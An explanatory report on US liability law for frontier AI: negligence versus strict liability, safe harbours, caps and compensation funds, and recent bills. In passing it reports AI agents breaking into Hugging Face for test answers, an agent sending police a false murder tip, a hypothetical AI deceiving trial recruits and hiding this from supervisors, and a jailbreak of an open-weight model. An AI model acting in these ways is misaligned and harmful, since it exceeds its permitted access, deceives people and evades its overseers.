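# Liability Shields and Compensation Funds for Harms Caused by Frontier AI

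## How liability works and how a statute can limit it

A liability shield is a statute that bars, caps or narrows lawsuits against a class of defendants. A no-fault compensation fund pays people harmed by a particular cause without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The United States has used both to protect industries that lawmakers feared would otherwise shrink or disappear. People now disagree about whether frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable at the time, should get similar treatment. Some want developers to face full liability. Others propose giving immunity to developers that meet safety conditions, paying victims from a fund, ending liability some years after a model's release, or capping what a developer can owe and requiring it to insure up to the cap.

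Two American laws from outside AI are the usual precedents. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Injured people must normally file a claim with the scheme before they can sue, and the Act restricts the lawsuits that may follow. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft over accidents that happen more than 18 years after delivery, but it left their liability for newer aircraft unchanged.

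### What a plaintiff must prove

Both laws limit tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person responsible (the defendant), usually for money. Judges in the 50 states have made most of this law case by case. State legislatures can change it by statute, and Congress can override it, which lawyers call preemption.

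The ordinary claim is negligence, which requires the plaintiff to prove duty, breach, causation and damages (Justia, *Torts Cases Outline*). Duty is seldom hard to establish when an AI system has caused bodily injury or property damage. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. That includes third parties, meaning anyone other than the system's developer, customers and users. Courts decide whether a company failed to take reasonable care by considering precedent, expert evidence and industry practice, and they treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of breach.

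Causation is harder to prove. The plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have occurred but for the breach, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, van der Merwe and colleagues observe, the victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was. Because the criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the injury, a court will also ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. States may well differ on this, as they have in lawsuits against gun manufacturers after mass shootings.

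The remaining element, damages, requires a kind of loss for which courts award money. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for lost revenue when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, and election interference hardly resembles the losses they usually compensate. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

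### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula. In the version in *Liability and Liability Insurance*, a defendant is negligent if the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss from it exceeds the burden of the precautions that might have prevented it.

Releasing a hypothetical AI model would bring society $200 million of benefit, of which the developer would capture $60 million before any safety or legal costs. The model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to third parties, and a $40 million safeguard would cut that chance to 4%. Expected harm, the probability times the loss, would then fall from $100 million to $40 million. Because the safeguard costs $40 million and reduces expected harm by $60 million, a developer that leaves it out is negligent under Hand's test. The release is worth $120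 million to society with the safeguard ($200 million less $40 million for the safeguard and $40 million of expected harm) and $100 million without it.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon, a requirement Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks they should drop. Training a frontier model is certainly uncommon, but van der Merwe and colleagues still expect courts to hesitate, because they are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically decline to hold a manufacturer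 strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left its control.

Product liability, the special law for makers of defective goods, is only partly strict, although it is often called strict. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it remains truly strict for manufacturing defects, where a particular unit was made incorrectly. For defects of design or warning, the plaintiff must show a reasonable alternative design or an inadequate warning, which is close to proving negligence. Since every copy of an AI model is the same, most complaints about a model's behaviour would presumably concern design or warnings. Software may also not count as a "product" at all. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on this question, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one.

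Under negligence, if courts make no mistakes, the invented developer spends $40 million on the safeguard, owes no damages and keeps $20 million of its $60 million income. Under full liability, meaning here strict liability with no upper limit, it would also expect to pay $40 million in damages, bringing its costs to $80 million. Without the safeguard, its costs would be $100 million. Both totals exceed its income, so it does not release the model, and society forgoes $120 million.

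How strongly this argument favours negligence depends on the numbers. In the general theory, let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society is the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h*. Shavell shows that strict liability and negligence both lead an injurer to choose this *x*. A strictly liable injurer bears the whole sum and so minimises it. Under negligence, an injurer finds it cheapest to spend exactly what the court demands and so escape liability.

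Negligence and full liability differ in their effect on what economists call the level of activity, meaning how often someone does the risky thing, or whether they do it at all. Under negligence, an injurer who takes reasonable care pays *x* but not *p(x)h*, the expected harm that remains, and so engages in too much of the risky activity. Suppose the model's total benefit were only $70 million, with the developer still capturing $60 million. A safe release would then cost society $80 million, more than the benefit, but under negligence the developer would still come out $20 million ahead and release the model. Under full liability the developer would bear the whole $80 million and would not release it. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* similarly argues that Hand's formula, even when applied perfectly, leaves reasonable risks with third parties and so permits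 too much risky activity.

Strict liability is also easier for judges to apply. They need only observe the harm, whereas under negligence they must determine the right precaution and then find out what the defendant did. The negligence standard leaves out anything a court cannot observe, which includes many of a frontier developer's decisions about what to test for and for how long.

### Compensation and deterrence

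Lawsuits are supposed to compensate people for their injuries and make potential injurers more careful, but they are an expensive way to provide compensation alone. *Liability of Medical Malpractice*, relying on studies from 1985 and 1986, put the overhead of the tort system at roughly 120% of the compensation paid, against 20% for large group health and disability insurance. Most of the difference is spent on establishing cause and fault, and the article concludes that this expense is worth incurring only if it prevents injuries. These figures are old, and Shavell's similar figure of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives draws on work from the same two years and one estimate from 2000.

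Liability is needed more to deter harm to third parties than harm to customers. Customers who understand a product's risk will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives companies some incentive to make products safer, but third parties have no such influence. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, would therefore let developers, users and intermediaries shift liability among themselves by contract, but not liability for harm to third parties, who take no part in the bargaining.

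In the invented case, the two jobs conflict. A safe release under negligence is the best outcome for society as a whole, but it leaves a 4% chance of a billion-dollar loss that the victims would bear themselves. The developer can't afford to take on that liability, because it has $20 million left after buying the safeguard and the expected harm is $40 million. Releasing the model safely and paying victims in full would therefore require another $20 million from customers, through higher prices, or from taxpayers.

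### The tools a legislature can use

The bluntest way to limit liability is immunity, which bars a class of lawsuits outright. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite Section 230 as an example. This provision of a 1996 American statute shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. With complete immunity, the hypothetical developer skips the safeguard and keeps all $60 million.

A safe harbour is a liability shield that applies only if the defendant has met stated conditions. If the condition is the $40 million safeguard, the developer can comply and keep $20 million, or refuse and face an expected loss of $40 million. It complies, and society gets its $120 million. An error-free negligence rule gives the same results, because under both rules a public body decides which precautions are enough. The safe harbour adds certainty, because a legislature or agency makes that decision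 before any harm occurs, whereas a court makes it afterwards. Under a negligence rule, if a careful developer saw more than an even chance that a court would wrongly find it negligent after an accident, its expected damages would exceed $20 million and it would withhold the model.

The drawback of this certainty is that the lawmaker may pick the wrong safeguard. Suppose the statute requires a $40 million measure that does nothing to reduce the risk. The developer adopts it, releases the model and keeps its $20 million, while society's gain falls to $60 million. Nobody has a financial reason to add the safeguard that works. This danger is why Weil and Arnold object to safe harbours that require only light measures, such as transparency and outside verification. They think such safe harbours would greatly weaken the incentive to do anything the statute does not expressly require.

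A damages cap limits how much a defendant can be made to pay. If the developer's strict liability is capped at $500 million, its expected damages without the safeguard fall to $50 million, which leaves a profit of $10 million. With the safeguard they are $20 million, and the developer only breaks even, so it releases the model without the safeguard. The cap has halved the damages that the safeguard avoids, from $60 million to $30 million, which is less than the safeguard's $40 million cost. Under strict liability, no other cap in this example would lead to a safe release, because the developer releases without the safeguard under any cap below $600 million and does not release at all under a higher one. The unsafe release is still worth $100 million to society, while full liability led to no release and therefore no benefit. Had the total benefit been $70 million, the same cap would have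 led to a release that cost society $30 million more than it was worth.

A company worth $500 million already has such a cap without any statute, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If it risks causing a billion dollars of harm, the calculation just given applies to it too. Shavell treats the two limits alike in theory, except that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability. Taking care removes all liability under negligence, but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability. In this example, a developer with more than $400 million to lose would still buy the safeguard under a negligence rule.

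A statute of repose ends liability a fixed time after a product is sold, even for injuries that happen later. (A statute of limitations runs from the injury or its discovery.) Its effect on how much care a developer takes depends on when the harm is likely to occur. If half the expected harm would fall after the deadline, expected damages halve and the developer again leaves out the safeguard. The same happens without a statute of repose if half the victims cannot trace their injuries to the model.

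With a no-fault fund, the industry pays a levy and the fund pays victims. If a flat levy of $40 million replaced lawsuits, the developer would make $20 million without the safeguard and lose $20 million with it. It would therefore omit the safeguard, and the fund would collect $40 million to cover $100 million of expected harm. Experience rating corrects this incentive by setting the levy according to the payer's own record or measured risk. A perfectly rated levy would be $100 million for the unsafe model and $40 million for the safe one. The developer would then face the same expected costs as under full liability, and would again choose not to release the model. Perfect rating also requires somebody to measure the risk in advance, which Weil and Arnold consider infeasible for AI.

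Compulsory insurance requires a company to buy cover for damages it might owe. The premium works like the rated levy if the insurer can see the safeguard and prices the policy accordingly, and like the flat levy if the insurer cannot see it and so charges every company the same. Either way, insurance gives a company no incentive to prevent harms for which it is not liable, a limit that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) builds into its analysis of frontier AI. A government backstop is a public promise to pay losses above what the industry and its insurers cover. Combined with the $500 million cap, it would pay victims the remaining $500 million without changing the developer's incentives.

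The table sets out the invented case in millions of dollars. The cap applies to strict liability, and the levy replaces lawsuits.

| Rule | Developer's expected profit with safeguard | Developer's expected profit without | Result | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (strict, unlimited) liability | −20 | −40 | No release | 0 |
| Negligence, no court errors | 20 | −40 | Safe release | 120 |
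| Complete immunity | 20 | 60 | Unsafe release | 100 |
| Cap of 500, or assets of 500 | 0 | 10 | Unsafe release | 100 |
| Flat levy of 40 | −20 | 20 | Unsafe release | 100 |
| Immunity if the right safeguard is in place | 20 | −40 | Safe release | 120 |

### Uncaptured benefits and uncaptured harms

Full liability blocks a worthwhile release here because the developer would pay for all of the harm while collecting only $60 million of the $200 million benefit. Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, discusses a compact statement of the problem by the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat. An actor's incentives are right when

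*m − qd = b − ph*

where *m* is the actor's own gain from a little more of the activity, *q* the chance of having to pay damages *d*, *b* the benefit to society, *p* the chance of harm and *h* its size. If the market price captures the whole social benefit, *m* equals *b*, and damages equal to the harm are correct. If *m* falls well short of *b*, full damages discourage something worth having. If the actor already collects nearly all the benefit and strangers bear the harm, anything less than full damages is a subsidy to danger. Hylton thinks existing law roughly follows this pattern, with negligence where outside benefits and outside harms are about in balance and strict liability where the harms far outweigh the benefits.

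Benefits that a developer does not capture are therefore a reason to grant it relief, just as harms it does not bear are a reason to hold it liable. But relief need not mean lower damages. If a legislature kept full liability and paid the developer $25 million on release, the safe release would earn the developer $5 million and the unsafe one would lose it $15 million. The developer would then release the model with the safeguard, without lawmakers having to specify the safeguard. Lower damages encourage the activity but discourage care, and Hylton warns against rules that improve one at the expense of the other. Legislatures rarely pay for benefits, however. *Negative liability* (2009) notes that the law has general rules that make people pay for the harm they do to others, but no general rule that rewards them for the good they do.

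Survey evidence suggests that frontier developers capture only a small part of the benefit their products give consumers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked some 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up AI tools for a month for a payment of between $1 and $500. The average user wanted about $124, which comes to $172 billion a year across all adult American users. Four leading vendors earned about $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. The gap is very large even allowing for the weaknesses of the comparison, which rests on hypothetical choices and leaves out what businesses pay.

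It is less clear that the gap supports a shield, because the survey measures value to users, and developers can charge users for that value. The invented case holds the developer's income fixed at $60 million, but if customers would pay another $25 million for the model, a safe release would be profitable under full liability without outside help. Hylton raised a similar objection about medicine, where patients mostly know that they are getting more than they pay for, so demand already reflects the benefit. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) starts from the premise that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. On that premise, $172 billion of user value means that the people who gain from AI could afford to cover the harm. Competition complicates this, since a developer that raises its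 price may lose customers to a rival that faces less liability.

A better argument for relief is that some of a developer's work benefits people who are neither developers nor customers, and safety research is the clearest example. Weil calls it a public good, because one company's discovery is hard to keep from the others and costs them little to use. In a related result, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model of one AI provider selling to several competing firms and finds that the provider may spend too little on safety because its fees do not return the full value of that spending. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Liability rewards a developer's safety research only through the damages that developer avoids, even when the research protects many others.

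## The case for keeping developers fully liable

A company that must pay for whatever harm its models do has a reason to look for every way of preventing it, including precautions that no lawmaker has heard of. The argument for full liability starts from this incentive and from the fact that developers know more about their own models than anyone who might write rules for them. Liability doesn't depend on a lawmaker picking the right safeguard in advance. It also rises with the risk, since a model with twice the expected harm brings its developer twice the expected damages, whether or not a regulator has noticed the danger.

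In 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier developers, Weil argued in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers should be liable for harm even when they follow best practice. Anthropic had written to lawmakers that safety research was too young for detailed rules, and that the state should instead deter companies by holding them responsible for actual catastrophes. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability only if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil agreed that it was too early for detailed rules, but objected that a company can follow best practice and still endanger people when the main technical problems remain unsolved. A company that must pay either way has a reason to check whether best practice is good enough.

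Third parties most need this protection, because they cannot bargain for a safer model or decline to be exposed to it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. An outsider could hardly have proved which precaution was missing when the developer had not yet noticed the break-in. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a briefing from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supports strict liability partly because the decisions a victim would have to examine are made inside a few laboratories.

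Some senior American officials also prefer lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is doubtful that existing law can provide that guarantee. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), courts also have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business using its model.

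### What negligence leaves out

Under existing law, most claims are decided under negligence, and Weil thinks courts ask too little when they apply it. Suppose OpenAI carries out all the usual training, testing and evaluation before releasing a model, and someone then defeats the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. The company would probably owe nothing, he argues, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. A court hearing a claim against an AI developer would probably also consider only particular precautions, and not whether the developer should have trained or released a poorly understood model.

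The decision whether to release a model may matter more than any safeguard. A developer might apply every known safeguard to a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon and still leave a serious risk that someone will use it to do so. The responsible course may then be to delay release until safeguards improve, but a negligence rule that covers only the developer's use of existing safeguards gives it no reason to wait.

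Weil proposes treating frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and holding developers strictly liable for the foreseeable harm it causes. Courts could extend the category to AI without a statute, although van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to hesitate. Porcaro, who supports the extension, concedes that courts have traditionally identified these activities by their risk of physical injury or property damage, whereas a hacked database or an automated scam causes data theft and financial loss. He thinks courts could stretch the doctrine to cover such losses, and that state legislatures could settle the matter themselves.

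One objection to strict liability is that it would stop useful work. Weil replies that if faster AI development is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at roughly the same pace. Expected damages would slow a release only when they approached its benefits, which is when society should want it slowed. This argument assumes that developers can charge for most of the good their models do, which the developer in the previous section's hypothetical could not do.

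### Punitive damages for near misses

Making developers pay for catastrophes has a more basic flaw. A developer whose AI system killed a million people could not pay the damages, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Weil therefore wants courts to act earlier, by adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation when a system does modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe too large to insure. The punitive damages would reflect the risk of that catastrophe.

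He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly and, instead of telling its supervisors, manipulates people into joining. Some fall ill and sue. Damages can compensate them for their injuries, but the case has also revealed that the system will deceive and coerce people in ways that neither its maker nor its user intended. A more capable system with the same flaw might have behaved well until it had the chance to do something far worse.

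The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Let *H* be the harm from a catastrophe, *L* the most that a developer and its insurers can pay, and *N* the number of near misses for each catastrophe. For damages in near misses to match the expected harm from catastrophes, each near miss must cost the developer *H/N*. A court can collect this only if

*H/N ≤ L*, or equivalently *H ≤ N × L*

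Weil notes that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably can't discourage the most extreme risks. If a developer and its insurers could pay $10 billion, the limit would be $10 trillion in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

Punitive damages for near misses would give the hypothetical developer with only $500 million of assets a reason to use the safeguard it left out. Suppose near misses are five times as likely as the catastrophe, so their probability is 50% without the safeguard and 20% with it, and only one of the two events can happen. If a court adds $100 million of punitive damages to each near miss, the developer's expected payments are $100 million without the safeguard and $40 million with it, the same as if it could pay for the catastrophe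 in full. The safeguard again saves more than it costs. Even with the safeguard, the developer would lose money by releasing the model, because punitive damages restore the drawback of full liability along with its incentive for care.

The example assumes that the safeguard reduces near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion, which may be too optimistic. Training can remove visible misbehaviour without removing its cause, and a developer that did only this would owe less in damages without making a catastrophe less likely. Courts would also need a way to estimate the size of the avoided catastrophe, and Weil asks technical researchers to develop one. He accepts that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may have to fall back on approving models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

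American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards well above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Under that rule of thumb, the $100 million award would require a near miss that did about $11 million of actual harm. The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of event Weil has in mind, yet Porcaro, writing that July, called the data compromise reported up to then fairly benign. The agents had gone after answers to a test of hacking skill. Where the actual harm is small, the permitted punitive award may be small too, even if the event revealed a great danger.

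### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks most scholars of AI liability have given up on negligence too quickly. Frontier models write, give advice, run software and act as agents, and a general duty of reasonable care can apply in each of these roles. Negligence also takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people who don't pay for it.

He qualifies his defence because he accepts that victims often cannot show what a developer did wrong. He would borrow a rule from product liability that lets plaintiffs prove a malfunction instead. If a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect of it, the case should go to the jury without further proof of carelessness. A company hacked by an AI agent could then rely on what the agent did, without having to reconstruct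 how the agent was trained.

For agents that go wrong on their own, this brings negligence quite close to strict liability in practice. A developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful, but it would have to explain why its agent behaved like a burglar. The two standards differ more when a model does what a malicious user asks, and when harm results from a risk that remained despite the developer's care. In the second case, negligence leaves the victim to bear the loss, which is hard to defend when the victim is a stranger who gained nothing from the model. Ramakrishnan's position becomes more attractive as more of a model's benefits also go to strangers.

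Under any form of liability, a developer that expects lawsuits has less reason to investigate its models' dangers or disclose what it finds, and society depends heavily on developers to do both. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Anthropic revealed in October 2026 that one of its research agents had tried to complete American visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company apparently found these incidents months later, by going back through its agents' logs. A company that owed damages for each such discovery might search less thoroughly.

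Strict liability removes part of this disincentive because victims don't have to prove fault, so they no longer need a memo showing that engineers knew of a danger. Such a memo could still help a victim prove causation, and under Weil's scheme it might increase the punitive award. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and he wants government bodies or credible outside experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong. Weil would rely mainly on liability and keep prior approval in reserve.

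### The bills

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, applies product liability to AI. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car whose maker the parents of an injured child can sue, in Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The bill settles the old doubt about whether software counts as a product by defining every AI system as one. It then gives victims four grounds for suing a developer in federal court:

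- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used it, or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

Only the fourth ground is strict, meaning that the plaintiff must show a defect but need not show carelessness. The first ground requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer design was available, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill does not define a defective condition for the fourth ground, so courts would have to decide whether a plaintiff could use it to avoid that proof. The court may, however, infer a defect from the incident if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else wholly explains this one.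 This inference resembles the malfunction rule Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence.

The AI LEAD Act also contains no safe harbour for developers who comply with safety regulations. Compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour, while a violation makes the system defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. The bill makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive a victim's rights or unreasonably limit liability, and it allows states to give stronger protection. It covers financial loss, damaged reputation and emotional distress as well as physical injury, so a victim of AI-assisted fraud could sue where ordinary negligence law might offer no remedy. A business that deploys someone else's model (a deployer) is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the model or intentionally misuses it.

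The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that the bill would also apply to harms that occurred before its enactment. Retroactive liability would help some victims but could not make past conduct more careful. Critics consider the bill a threat to innovation, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that it would set back American AI and the economy. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

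The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is narrower and much stricter. The institute published it in July 2026 as a model for state legislatures. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which is the step Weil wants courts to take, and makes developers strictly liable for any catastrophic harm their models cause. A harm is catastrophic if it includes

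- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, in one event or over twelve months;
- more than $1 billion of property damage over twelve months; or
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Act applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and that develop or control a general-purpose model capable of such harm. If several developers contributed, for example because one built the original model and another retrained it, a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the developers must then divide it among themselves. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

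The ARCH Act exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, toolmakers, universities and ordinary users from claims under the Act if they are independent of the developer. Victims keep their existing claims for negligence, product liability and fraud, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could still face a negligence suit. The developer cannot pass its own liability on to another company, because any contract requiring that company to reimburse it is void.

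These thresholds apply the strictest rule where liability is weakest, because a developer may be unable to pay for the catastrophes the Act covers. The Act neither requires insurance nor provides punitive damages for near misses. If an accident killed 40 people and might have killed 40,000, the victims would have only the claims they already have, unless it also met one of the other thresholds. Weil would reserve his heaviest damages for such an accident. The high thresholds do make the bill easier to defend politically, since it doesn't cover everyday errors.

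Hawley returned to the subject after the Hugging Face incident, holding a Senate hearing on AI agents on 30 September 2026. At about the same time, he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it the next day as a plan. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises the bill's main clauses in Chinese. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly.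 Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley spoke of punishing reckless design, but the bill's phrases "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" describe negligence. The bill avoids the problem of an agent's intent by focusing on the developer's precautions. It would also impose criminal penalties for conduct close to ordinary carelessness, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, instead wanted strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury, and a right for victims of agents' cyberattacks to sue for their losses.

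A week later, Representative Lori Trahan went further than Hawley and Murphy. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft of 7 October 2026, would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue.

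The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines liability with regulation. It would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This combination is the closest to what Ramakrishnan recommends, although he would use negligence as the standard of liability.

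| Proposal | Form | When the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Careless design or warnings, a broken express promise, or a dangerous defect |
| ARCH Act | Model state bill, July 2026 | Its frontier model causes catastrophic harm, whatever care it took |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate proposal, October 2026 | It lacks reasonable safeguards and should have known its agent could hack |
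| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft, October 2026 | Its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, December 2026 | Its model takes an unintended action against a third party |

The Hugging Face break-in falls far below the ARCH Act's thresholds. Under the AI LEAD Act, a design claim depends on the product's condition at the time of sale or distribution, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover agents still in testing. Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the gaps in product liability for this kind of reason. The AI Agent Accountability Act fits the facts best, but someone would still have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable.

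### Objections and replies

Strict liability might curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses, Kahn warns, and it might simply not work.

Full liability does threaten open release. A developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer can't recall the model or stop others from removing its safeguards. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would still be strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derived model. Hylton's argument for relief is especially strong here because most of the benefit of a free download goes to people other than the developer. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they consider good for defence and transparency.

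Supporters of liability can answer that open release is dangerous precisely because developers lose control of the model. 葉 also reports that the British security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The ARCH Act would not affect smaller models, and a government that values open models could subsidise them without reducing developers' liability for harm. Supporters would find it harder to answer the objection that American courts may have little power over companies like Moonshot.

 

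Weil concedes the point about foreign developers. They would owe damages if they harmed people in a country with strong liability rules, but a judgment is worth little against a company with no assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. The AI LEAD Act instead requires foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, and it lets victims sue the deployer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An American business running a Chinese model would then be liable in the developer's place. That gives the business a good reason to choose models carefully, but it may have little ability to test them.

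If a developer bears the whole risk of a catastrophe while a customer decides how to use the model and keeps the profit, the developer may prefer to replace the customer and sell the finished service itself. It would then control the risk and collect more of the income. The ARCH Act encourages this by exempting deployers and voiding their promises to reimburse developers. Weil and Arnold would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, so long as third parties keep their claims. The party best able to prevent an accident could then agree to pay for the harm. The institute responds that large developers use such contracts to push liability onto small companies that can't test or repair the model. Even under its bill, a developer could still manage the risk without taking over the customer's business, by charging more for risky uses, insisting on monitoring or turning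 customers away.

The two sides disagree more deeply about misuse. A model that helps a million programmers find security flaws will also help some thieves find them, and under strict liability the developer pays for the harm the thieves do but cannot charge for all the good the model does. Ramakrishnan puts misuse and these outside benefits first among his reasons for preferring negligence. Weil responds by comparing AI with guns, whose makers Congress shielded in 2005 from liability for crimes committed with their products. He observes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse and are trying to. His argument is convincing for requests to design a pathogen, which few honest users will make, but weaker for computer security, where attackers and defenders often want the same help. Still, the thief may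 be penniless or impossible to find, in which case the victim will usually bear the loss unless the developer pays.

Causation remains a problem under all of these rules, since even strict liability requires victims to trace the harm to a particular model. Weil accepts that liability works poorly for long causal chains. For instance, if one company publishes a powerful model and its rivals rush out careless products to keep up, people injured by those products could not realistically sue the first company.

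The evidence of more direct harms is often in the developer's logs. Ohm told senators that current law does not require AI companies to report when attackers hack or exploit their most advanced models, as 葉 recounts. In October 2026 a White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, according to Eastland. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, asked Congress at the Senate hearing to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties, LaCasse reports. A duty to disclose logs may matter as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability, because even a strictly liable developer has less reason to take care when victims cannot trace their injuries to its model.

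## The case for immunity in exchange for safety measures

Developers might open their logs more willingly in exchange for protection from certain lawsuits. Supporters of conditional immunity propose giving this protection to developers that meet safety standards and let outsiders check their work. The value of such a safe harbour depends on the safeguard it requires. In the hypothetical case, it led to a safe release if lawmakers chose the right safeguard and an unsafe release if they did not.

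*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest case for the trade. Ball accepts that tort law is useful when businesses use AI, and he credits judges with responding to harms that have happened, whereas legislators often guess at future ones. But he objects to using lawsuits to decide how well a developer must guard its models against misuse by customers.

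### Why courts may set poor standards

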